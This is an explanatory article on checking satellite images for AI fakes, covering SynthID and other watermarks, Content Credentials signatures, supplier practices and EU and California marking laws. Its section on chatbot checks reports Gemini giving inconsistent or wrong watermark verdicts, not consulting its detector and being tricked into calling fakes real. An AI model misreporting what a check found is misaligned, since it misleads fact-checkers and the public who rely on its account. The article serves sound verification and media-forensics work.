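| System | All kinds of handling, random strength | Spatial changes, random strength | Combined changes, harshest strength |
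|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O (Google) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 91% | 84% | 56% |
| Video Seal 1.0 (Meta) | 89% | 68% | 31% |
| TrustMark-Q (Adobe) | 79% | 41% | 21% |
| InvisMark (Microsoft) | 70% | 61% | 7% |

SynthID-O's results are impressive, but Google's own researchers chose which kinds of handling to test, which may favour their system. They tested the version for partners, not the one in Google's products. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday pictures, so the results may overstate how well the watermark survives in satellite images.

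### Compression, screenshots, crops and screen recordings

Compression removes fine detail every time someone saves or posts a picture, but SynthID seems to withstand it well. SynthID-O detected the watermark 99.99% of the time after changes that reduce picture quality, even at the harshest strength. That figure covers the whole group of changes, with no separate results for JPEG compression or repeated reposting.

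A screenshot copies the pixels on the screen, including the watermark in them, but not a signed record attached to the original file. It may also shrink the picture, add part of a web page around it and compress the result. The closest laboratory test combined changes to the image, and SynthID-O's success rate fell only to 98%. In a separate test on smaller photographs, averaging 469 by 387 pixels, it found over 97% of the marks at the harshest strengths.

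Real cases also suggest that SynthID survives screenshots. After the American senator Mitch McConnell went into hospital in June 2026, a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show him in bed, in distress and covered in tubes. The fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in it. According to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the mark was still readable after people had shared screenshots of the picture on several platforms. The headline leaves out earlier successes, such as the painted-aircraft picture in March.

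Cropping does little damage to an invisible watermark if enough of the picture remains, because it removes some marked pixels but doesn't add unmarked ones. SynthID-O detected over 99.9% of marks after spatial changes, even at the harshest strength. A forger who crops off the visible Gemini logo will therefore usually leave the invisible mark in place. Below some size, a crop must contain too little of the mark to read, but Gowal and colleagues don't break down their results by crop size.

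Screen recordings are the least certain of the four. Most frames may show the genuine map, the menus or someone typing a request. The generated picture fills only part of the remaining frames, and video compression blurs it. A checker should therefore submit a sharp frame cropped to the generated picture. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often SynthID survives being recorded and cropped this way.

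A screen recording fooled another kind of detector. Henk van Ess recorded himself making his Google Earth picture of refugees near the Mexican border, then ran the clip through Hive, a commercial AI detector. PC Gamer reports that Hive gave a 99.2% certainty that the clip was real, and Tech Brew that a popular detector gave it a 0.8% likelihood of being AI. BOOM gives Hive's score as 1%. All three are almost certainly reporting the same result.

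PC Gamer points out that Hive's verdict was correct in a narrow sense, because the clip was a real recording of someone using a computer. The verdict also doesn't show that the watermark had disappeared, since Hive looks for signs of AI generation and is not Google's tool for reading SynthID watermarks.

### A marked patch in an unmarked image

If a forger pastes an AI-made crater back into the original satellite image, only the pasted patch carries a watermark. A toy model shows why this makes the watermark much harder to detect than cropping does. SynthID's decoder is a neural network and works differently from the model, but any detector that gives one verdict for a whole picture has a similar problem.

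In a toy example, a picture has 1024 by 1024 pixels, or 1,048,576 in all, and its natural grain varies by about 10 brightness levels. The watermark embedder follows a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, raising each plus pixel by 0.586 levels and lowering each minus pixel by the same amount. To read the watermark, the detector adds up the brightness of the plus pixels and subtracts that of the minus pixels.

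In an unmarked picture, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. The grain leaves a random total with a standard deviation of 10 × √1,048,576 = 10,240. In a fully marked picture, the mark contributes 0.586 × 1,048,576, or about 614,000. The score is therefore

614,000 ÷ 10,240 ≈ 60 standard deviations

A threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations would keep false alarms to 0.1%, so a score of 60 leaves no doubt.

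Now suppose a forger cuts out a marked square of 128 by 128 pixels, which is 1/64 of the picture, and pastes it into an unmarked picture of the same size. The mark's contribution falls to 1/64 of what it was, but the grain still comes from every pixel:

60 × 1/64 ≈ 0.9

This is far below the threshold, so the detector would nearly always miss the patch. If it looks at the patch alone, however, it leaves out most of the grain. Random grain grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so it falls to 1/8, and the score is

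60 × √(1/64) = 7.5

Cropping a fully marked picture to the same square would also give 7.5. The crop and the paste can keep the same marked pixels, but the paste surrounds them with unmarked pixels that add only noise.

The square's position is usually unknown, so the detector has to test about 800,000 possible positions, each of which could produce a false alarm. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 0.1% would require a threshold of up to about 6. A square with an expected score of 7.5 would still exceed that threshold about 93% of the time.

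A smaller patch is harder to find. In a picture of this size, the 100-pixel-wide crater beside the hospital in the earlier example would score about 0.6 over the whole picture and 5.9 by itself, so a full search would find it a little less than half the time. But an investigator who already suspects the crater can crop closely around it instead of searching. The threshold could then drop back to 3.1, which the crater would easily pass.

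It is therefore worth running a SynthID detector on both the whole picture and a close crop of the suspicious part. How much this helps is unknown, because nobody appears to have published how small a pasted patch can be and still be detected. Gowal and colleagues list watermarks that cover only part of a file as a problem for future work.

### Watermarks that show their own location

In *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta present a watermark designed for this problem. They explain that ordinary watermarks give one result for the whole picture and become harder to detect as the marked area shrinks. Their system instead gives every pixel its own detection score and its own copy of a 32-bit message, producing a map of where the watermark is.

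The system learns to draw this map during training. The software marks a picture, then combines the marked and unmarked versions so that one fills a random shape, such as a rectangle or the outline of an object, and the other fills the rest. It also crops, rotates or compresses the result. The watermark reader has to recover both the shape and the message, and it is penalized for each pixel it gets wrong.

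To judge the whole picture from the same map, the system calculates the share of pixels that seem to be marked, and the user decides how large that share must be for the picture to count as watermarked. Fairness is part of this choice, because an artist who used AI to retouch one corner may not want the whole work labelled. For satellite images, a newsroom would want a very low limit, since the hospital crater fills only about 1% of the picture. But a lower limit also makes it easier for a few stray pixels to cause a false alarm.

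Sander and colleagues marked five areas in each picture, each covering about 10% of the surface and carrying a different message, then flipped the pictures and changed the contrast. The area shared by the system's outlines and the true areas still averaged more than 85% of their combined area, and the system read more than 95% of the message bits correctly. Because it groups pixels by message, it could in principle show that two patches came from different AI tools.

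The hospital crater is still smaller than the areas in this test. The system shrinks every picture to a fixed size, 256 by 256 pixels in the published version, which would leave the crater about 25 pixels wide. Cropping the picture first would again help. A watermark that can locate small areas isn't necessarily stronger in other ways. In Google's tests on fully marked pictures, Watermark Anything was less reliable than SynthID-O, although it did better overall than the other systems tested.

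*Mask Image Watermarking* (2025) describes a later system, MaskMark, that also locates marks. MaskMark's reader has a separate part that only finds marked pixels, while Watermark Anything finds the pixels and reads the message in one step. The paper contrasts both with an older approach that puts two marks in a picture. One carries the message, and the other is deliberately fragile, so damage to it shows where someone edited the picture.

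These systems could help check satellite images in two ways. If an AI company marks its editor's output, a pasted crater appears as a marked patch in an unmarked scene. If a satellite company marks its genuine images before release, the crater leaves a gap in the mark. The second method would catch edits from any tool, including Photoshop, but only in images the company had marked.

A missing watermark is useful evidence of tampering only if ordinary handling leaves the mark intact. Sander and colleagues describe this as the biggest difficulty for fragile watermarks, which must both survive compression and break when someone makes a malicious edit. They say EditGuard, a recent system with two marks, doesn't withstand cropping or changes of perspective.

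Neither approach can outline a false crater in a fully regenerated picture, because the AI company's mark would cover the whole scene and the satellite company's mark might be damaged everywhere. For the same reason, the SynthID heat map of the painted-aircraft picture couldn't show whether the airfield was real.

### Did the mark fail, or the tool that reads it?

People have mostly checked for SynthID by uploading a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking about it. Gemini is supposed to send the file to the SynthID reader and report the result. A wrong answer can mean that the mark is missing, the reader made a mistake, Gemini never used the reader, or Gemini misreported the result.

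Google had said people could check its Google Earth pictures for the SynthID watermark themselves, but testers had trouble doing so. According to BOOM, van Ess ran his Google Earth pictures through Google's VerifyAI tool, which found no SynthID. BBC Verify tricked Gemini into calling its own Google Earth fakes real.

Both results weaken Google's claim that people could easily check a picture, but they provide little evidence about the mark itself. BOOM doesn't specify whether van Ess submitted original pictures, screenshots or frames from his recording, or explain how BBC Verify tricked Gemini. If the files were originals, the mark should have been at its strongest, and a fault in the checking tools would be the more likely explanation.

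In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted a version in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. For *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, reporters at The Intercept gave Gemini three files: the White House picture as saved from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version.

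Gemini's first answer was that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's looked like the original. After The Intercept published this finding, Google told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result, so they tried again. The second answer was that the White House picture was "an authentic photograph", with no mention of SynthID. Less than an hour later, the third answer was that the picture was not made with Google AI, this time with a reference to SynthID.

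The second answer was clearly the chatbot's failure, because Gemini did not use SynthID as asked and described the crying woman as "stoic", as if it had been given the other picture. The first and third answers are harder to explain. Either Gemini first reported a mark that wasn't there, or the later check missed a real one. Google never explained the difference. The White House did not dispute that someone had altered the picture, so only the use of Google's AI remained in doubt.

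Fact-checkers later found a repeatable fault in Gemini. *Warning*, Maarten Schenk's analysis for the site Lead Stories, describes a test with an AI-made picture of a robot, a real photograph of a person, and a short video of each. In four separate chats, Schenk uploaded a real file and an AI file, varying the order, and asked about the watermark each time. Gemini always gave the second file the same result as the first. It reported no watermark in the AI picture when the real photograph came first, and reported one in the real photograph when the AI picture came first.

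The files were originals, so neither compression nor cropping could explain the errors. The errors also went in both directions, which points to a problem with how Gemini handled the results. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site's own tests seemed to confirm this. The fault made Gemini repeat an answer, so it doesn't easily explain The Intercept's results, which kept changing.

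Chatbots can also judge a picture without reading any watermark, so their errors are not evidence of how well watermarks survive. In the November AFP report *AI's blind spot*, Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) describe a chatbot that was asked whether a viral picture of a Philippine lawmaker was real and failed to recognise it as a fake, even though it had generated the picture. In a trial of several chatbots, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models wrongly accepted an AI-made picture of an aircraft window as real.

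A dedicated website lets people check for the watermark without using a chatbot. According to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, Google opened its SynthID detector, previously limited to journalists and researchers, to everyone in October 2026. A checker can now submit the same file to the website and to Gemini. If the website finds the mark and Gemini doesn't, the problem is with the chatbot. If the website finds the mark in an earlier copy but not in a repost, the handling in between probably damaged it.

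The dedicated detector may make mistakes too. Two weeks after the public launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. They may not have known if someone else had edited the pictures, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests at least some of the results were wrong.

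BriefTea reports that Google receives a million verification requests a day, so even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If 900,000 of those requests involved unmarked files and the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag 900 files every day. Google may use a stricter threshold with a lower false-alarm rate, but the detector would then miss more damaged watermarks.

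### What to conclude from a mark, or from none

A reliable SynthID result shows that a Google tool, or another tool that uses the system, produced at least some of the pixels. It doesn't show that the event in the picture didn't happen. If a Google tool had added the colour to Vantor's image of the burning ship at Konarak, the edited image would have carried the mark even though the ship really was burning.

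A watermark alone can't show which part of a picture is false, so an investigator who finds one should still look for the base image.

The absence of a mark is much weaker evidence than its presence, partly because each detector recognizes marks from only some AI tools. Google's SynthID watermark has spread quickly. Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, and Talk Android's *It's official* later put the total at more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, alongside signed metadata. The South Korean internet company Kakao and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs are also adopting it.

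But Google and OpenAI don't share a detector. Schenk notes that Gemini can recognise only marks from Google's tools, and that pictures from ChatGPT need OpenAI's separate checking site. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, also describes Google's detector as limited to Google's AI. An investigator who tries only one site could miss a readable mark from the other company.

Many editors don't add SynthID. TNW mentions open-source models and the products of companies that haven't adopted it. Someone who wants to deceive can choose an editor without it, and some very capable ones, such as Qwen-Image-Edit, are available to download. A crater drawn by hand in Photoshop won't have an AI company's mark either. Some tools are also advertised as removing SynthID, and Gowal and colleagues accept that no watermark can be perfectly secure.

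Finding no watermark should change an investigator's mind only slightly, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the suspicious images a newsroom receives are fake, 40% of the fakes come from tools whose watermarks it can read, and it detects 99% of those watermarks. When a check finds no watermark, the chance that the image is fake falls only from 50% to about 38%. If forgers learn to avoid those tools and only 10% of fakes carry a readable watermark, the chance falls to about 47%.

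## Can signed records of origin prove which image is genuine?

A satellite company can authenticate its images by attaching a signed record of origin to each file. If someone then edits a crater into an image, the record no longer matches the file, whichever tool they used. Watermarks on AI output are more limited because they can't reveal a fake made with a tool that doesn't add them.

A valid record can prove that a file is exactly what the company released. It is much less useful on social media, where most people see a screenshot or a recompressed copy with no record. Few suppliers of overhead images seem to publish signatures outsiders can check.

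### What a record contains

The main standard for signed records of origin is Content Credentials. C2PA (2026), the industry coalition behind it, describes the format in a technical specification, now at version 2.3. C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard by February 2026.

Suppose that the company named in the invented hospital example really did photograph the hospital on 14 June, and that its picture shows an unbroken lawn. The record would have these parts:

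| Part | What it would contain for the hospital picture |
|---|---|
| Assertions | Separate statements, such as the capture time and the processing steps |
| Content hash | A number calculated from the file, which ties the record to it |
| Ingredients | The source images, each with its own record if it has one |
| Claim | A list of the assertions, with a hash of each |
| Claim signature | A code that only the holder of a secret key could have made from the claim |

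The content hash and the ingredients are assertions. The signature covers the whole claim, but the signer doesn't vouch for everything in it. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own, from "gathered" ones, such as text a user typed in. A caption attributing damage to an air strike could therefore appear in a valid record without the signer having vouched for it.

The company can also obtain a time-stamp from an independent authority. The time-stamp proves that the signature existed by a certain moment, but not when the satellite took the picture. The Russian defence ministry could have signed and time-stamped its MH17 photographs on 21 July 2014, and the records would have been valid even if the photographs were a month older than their labels.

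If someone opens the hospital picture in an editor that supports the standard and asks it to add a crater, the editor should sign a new record that lists the original as an ingredient. It can also mark the region that changed. The label for this kind of edit comes from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (IPTC, 2023) defines the edit as combining AI output with other media, for example through inpainting. IPTC has since renamed the label "Edited using Generative AI". The label doesn't show whether AI replaced part of the image or regenerated all of it.

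An investigator can't fully check an ingredient later, because the record usually leaves out the original file. According to C2PA, the editing software checks the ingredient when adding it and stores the result, which later readers have to trust. The format also allows a small preview of the original, which may be more useful to them because it could show the lawn without the crater.

### Why one changed pixel breaks the match

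A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number. A toy version shows how a small change affects the result. Take four pixels of lawn with brightnesses of 180, 178, 181 and 179. Start with the first pixel, then repeatedly multiply by 31, add the next pixel and keep the last three digits:

31 × 180 + 178 = 5,758 → 758

31 × 758 + 181 = 23,679 → 679

31 × 679 + 179 = 21,228 → 228

The hash is 228. If someone darkens the second pixel by one level, to 177, the same steps give 757, 648 and finally 267. No viewer would notice the darker pixel, but the hash no longer matches.

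A forger could defeat this toy function by also changing the last pixel from 179 to 140, which brings the hash back to 228. Real records use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash.

The forger could instead put a new hash in the record, which is why the company also needs a signature. RSA, a common signing method, works like this with tiny numbers. The company publishes 1,073 and 5 but keeps 605 secret. To sign the hash *h*, it calculates

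*s* = *h*⁶⁰⁵ mod 1,073

where "mod" means the remainder after division. For a hash of 228, *s* is 487. Anyone can check this with the public numbers, because 487⁵ mod 1,073 = 228. The edited file's hash is 267, so the old signature doesn't fit, and the forger needs the secret number to make a new one.

With numbers this small, the forger could factor 1,073 into 29 and 37 and use them to work out the secret. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice.

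In Content Credentials, the company signs a claim that contains a hash of each assertion, and one of those assertions contains a hash of the picture. If anyone changes the picture, an assertion or the claim, a hash or the signature no longer matches. A forger can still delete the record. They can also sign the fake with another key, so software that reads the record must also check whether the signer is known.

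A screenshot loses the original image's signed record because the computer makes a new file from only the colours on the display. A device could sign the screenshot itself, and IPTC has added a "Screen capture" label for such files. But the signature would prove only that the pixels had appeared on a screen, and a screenshot of a fake would get the same label.

### From the satellite to the map

A news photograph may need only a crop before publication, but a satellite image usually goes through terrain correction, sharpening and stitching, and a map service then cuts the result into tiles. After any of these steps, a hash calculated on the satellite no longer matches the image.

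The chain stays intact only if the software at each step checks the record of the file it receives, lists that file as an ingredient and signs the result. If one step doesn't, the chain ends there, although a later company can start a new one. In C2PA's example, someone crops a picture in a tool without Content Credentials and then opens it in one that supports them. The new signer implicitly vouches for the crop. Google could likewise sign a mosaic of unsigned images, but readers would have to trust Google about everything that had happened to those images since capture.

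Crosby and Brenning, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, present trusted hardware that would start the chain of signatures at the satellite by signing an image's content, capture time and location. This could make it harder for an operator's own staff to change an image before its release, but later processing steps would still need signatures. Guardtime's *EO Data Provenance with KSI Blockchain* (2020) proposed hashing the processing algorithms as well as the images. Investigators could then tell whether the software that corrected an image was the version the supplier named.

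Online maps often split their images into tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, each a separate file. Each zoom level has four times as many tiles as the one before. At zoom level 18, where houses are easy to see, a map of the whole world has 4¹⁸ tiles, or about 69 billion.

A company could cover many tiles with one signature by using a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that C2PA already uses to check parts of a video. With four tiles, the company would hash each one, combine the first two hashes into a new hash, and do the same with the last two. It would then combine those two results into a single "root" hash and sign that.

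A reader who has only the third tile can recalculate the root from the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. Doubling the number of tiles adds one hash to this check, so a map of 69 billion tiles would need 36 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they would add 1,152 bytes to a tile.

No major map service appears to offer this. It also wouldn't authenticate a screenshot, which usually joins parts of several tiles and may resize them or add place names.

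### Which suppliers offer something to check?

The satellite company Satellogic has digitally signed every delivery since 8 September 2025. According to Satellogic's *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables*, each package contains a signed list of the SHA-256 hash of every file, including the preview picture. The signature uses RSA, and anyone can download the public key without an account, so a newsroom that received a package from a customer could check it without contacting Satellogic.

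The standard verification doesn't detect added files, so it would still succeed if a forger put a fake picture in a genuine package. A journalist therefore has to check that the picture is on the signed list.

The radar satellite company Capella Space offers weaker evidence to outsiders. Its *Digital signature digest file* describes lists of hashes that come with each order, but it describes no signature on those lists. A stranger could send a journalist a fake image along with a new list of hashes calculated to match it. The hashes are still useful to a customer who gets the list directly from Capella.

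The EU's system is the most open of the three. The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem, which distributes data from the Sentinel satellites, keeps signed records called traces. They show when someone created, copied or deleted a data product, or declared it obsolete. A trace can also list the earlier products that went into a new one, so users can follow the processing from raw data to a corrected image.

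Anyone can search the traces by name or checksum without logging in. Traces can cover the separate files inside a product, so an investigator who receives a single Sentinel-2 band may be able to confirm it is unaltered. A JPEG exported from the same data has a different checksum and no trace.

Planet's download software can check the files in an order against a list of checksums, but this mainly protects the customer. No public documentation appears to describe Content Credentials on images from Planet, Vantor or Airbus, a major European supplier.

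Google Earth doesn't seem to offer a way to confirm that a screenshot is genuine. The best substitute is a link to the view, because the web address includes the camera's position. Anyone who opens the link sees the place in Google Earth itself, although Google may have updated the imagery since the screenshot was taken.

### Finding the record of a stripped copy

Because records are easy to remove, C2PA also allows "soft bindings", which let people use the picture itself to find a missing record. A company using them stores a copy of the record online. It then either adds an invisible watermark that points to the record, or calculates a fingerprint, a short description that changes little when someone compresses or resizes the picture.

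A simple fingerprint of a picture records whether each of the 64 squares in an 8 by 8 grid is lighter or darker than average. A screenshot of the whole picture would have almost the same fingerprint as the original, but so would the fake. In a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, each square is 128 pixels wide, so a crater 100 pixels wide touches at most four of them. Software that allows ten differences would almost certainly match the fake to the genuine image's record.

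A watermark can cause the same mistake, because a pasted crater leaves about 99% of the marked pixels in place. C2PA therefore doesn't allow a soft binding, such as a watermark, to replace the hash. Software that finds a record this way should show the stored original beside the copy, so that readers can see the original has no crater. Showing only the company's name and a tick would make the fake more convincing.

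A supplier could also search its archive for the original. Investigators already compare images with archives by hand, but software could line up the two pictures and subtract one from the other. A pasted crater would stand out clearly, but less so if AI had regenerated the whole picture, because the rest would also differ from the original.

No large supplier appears to offer the public such a search. It would be especially useful when a company is withholding images, because the company could confirm a match without releasing the original. The company could also publish the hash of each withheld image immediately. Nobody could reconstruct the image from its hash, but once the image was released, anyone could use the hash to check that the file had not changed since the hash was published.

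### Watermarks that break where someone edits

A supplier could also add a semi-fragile watermark to its genuine images. According to *Semi-fragile Tamper Detection and Recovery based on Region Categorization* (2018), such a watermark should survive compression and mild enhancement but break where someone has tampered with the image.

*Image content dependent semi-fragile watermarking with localized tamper detection* (2021) calculates such a mark from blocks of the picture measuring 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels. The check produces an error map that shows the tampered areas. A classifier used these maps to sort pictures as clean, harmlessly modified, tampered, or both harmlessly modified and tampered, and was right 97.97% of the time. The hospital crater would cover about 150 of the larger blocks, enough to stand out if the rest of the mark survived. But the researchers intended the method for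 critical documents, not satellite images.

A more recent system, Waterlo, adds a mark that disappears in the altered regions, according to *A Survey of Defenses Against AI-Generated Visual Media* (2024).

Many satellite images have more than three bands, which provides another place to hide a mark. In 2011, Jordi Serra-Ruiz and David Megías proposed a semi-fragile watermark for remote-sensing images that uses each pixel's values across all the bands. It can survive moderate compression and show which blocks someone has forged. It would probably help little with a picture on social media, which has only red, green and blue bands.

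Terrain correction could also break the watermark everywhere in an image, because it recalculates every pixel. The supplier would have to add the watermark after the final correction, and a map company could still destroy it by reprocessing the image. Scientists may also object to a watermark that slightly changes their measurements. A supplier could avoid this by marking only its previews and press pictures, which are also the easiest images for a forger to copy.

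### Marking laws in the EU and California

Recent laws require AI companies to mark artificial images, but they don't appear to require satellite companies to sign genuine ones. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input. Ordinary sharpening would probably qualify, but adding a crater would not. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) accept metadata and watermarks, so the mark can be invisible.

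Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act's definition covers images that resemble existing places, objects and events as well as people, so it should include a realistic image of a fake crater at a real hospital. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include things that could plausibly exist. The duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, and an anonymous propagandist is unlikely to obey it.

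A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The final code dropped some requirements from the first draft but added technical detail and specific labels, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). In July, the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

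California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers AI generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, let users add a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. AB 853, an October 2025 amendment, delayed these requirements and added others for platforms and camera makers.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: deepfake labels, and marks from newly released generators |
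| 2 August 2026 | California: marks and detection tools from large AI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: marks from generators already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must show users the origin data in files |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: providers need an interoperable way to detect watermarks |
| 1 January 2028 | California: new cameras and phones must offer to record origin data |

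Google launched and withdrew its Google Earth tool just before the August duties began. The EU's labelling rule also doesn't apply to older images, such as the Bahrain fake. The February deadline could help investigators who now have to try Google's and OpenAI's detectors separately.

California's platform rule may help satellite images more than the duties on AI companies do. It forbids large social media, file-sharing and messaging services and search engines from knowingly removing origin data when keeping it is technically feasible. If a satellite company signed a picture, its record should then be more likely to survive posting, though a screenshot of the picture would still lack the record.

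Neither law seems to require Google Earth to authenticate its ordinary imagery. But if Google brought back the image generator, it would have to meet the marking duties for AI providers. Reed Smith notes that the EU duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply to platforms that only distribute other people's AI images.

These laws mostly don't cover satellite operators either. Article 50 concerns AI output, so it would affect an operator only if it used AI to generate images or alter them substantially. California's camera rule applies to makers of devices for sale in the state, so it probably doesn't cover a company that sells images taken by its own satellites.

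### Who could signing exclude?

If editors come to expect signed images, they may distrust people who can't sign theirs or are afraid to, such as villagers who photograph a flood with a camera on a kite or a resident who films a crater from a roof. Data in a signed image about the device, time and place could help the authorities find them. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats this metadata as a new source of data that others can store and use, and examines its connections to identity systems.

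C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't include people's identities, that signing is optional and that anyone can use the specification without paying royalties. It also describes how a human rights organisation could remove information about the person who filmed an abuse and then sign the edited version. C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which people automatically trust unsigned media less. But in its FAQ, C2PA begins with "Maybe" when answering whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

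These replies address privacy better than exclusion. A free specification doesn't make a small group a recognised signer, and C2PA can't control how newsrooms treat unsigned pictures. ESA describes a project called SITH that would use background checks and certifications to rate companies that handle satellite data. It is meant to let buyers use more suppliers safely, but a small company that can't afford certification might lose customers.

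Relying only on signed images could also leave newsrooms with less evidence. Planet and Vantor both withheld images of the Middle East in 2026, so a newsroom that accepted only signed files from large suppliers would have had few recent pictures of the region. A more sensible policy would let newsrooms do fewer checks on a file with a valid signature, and still accept an unsigned kite photograph if Sentinel-2 images and residents' videos support it.
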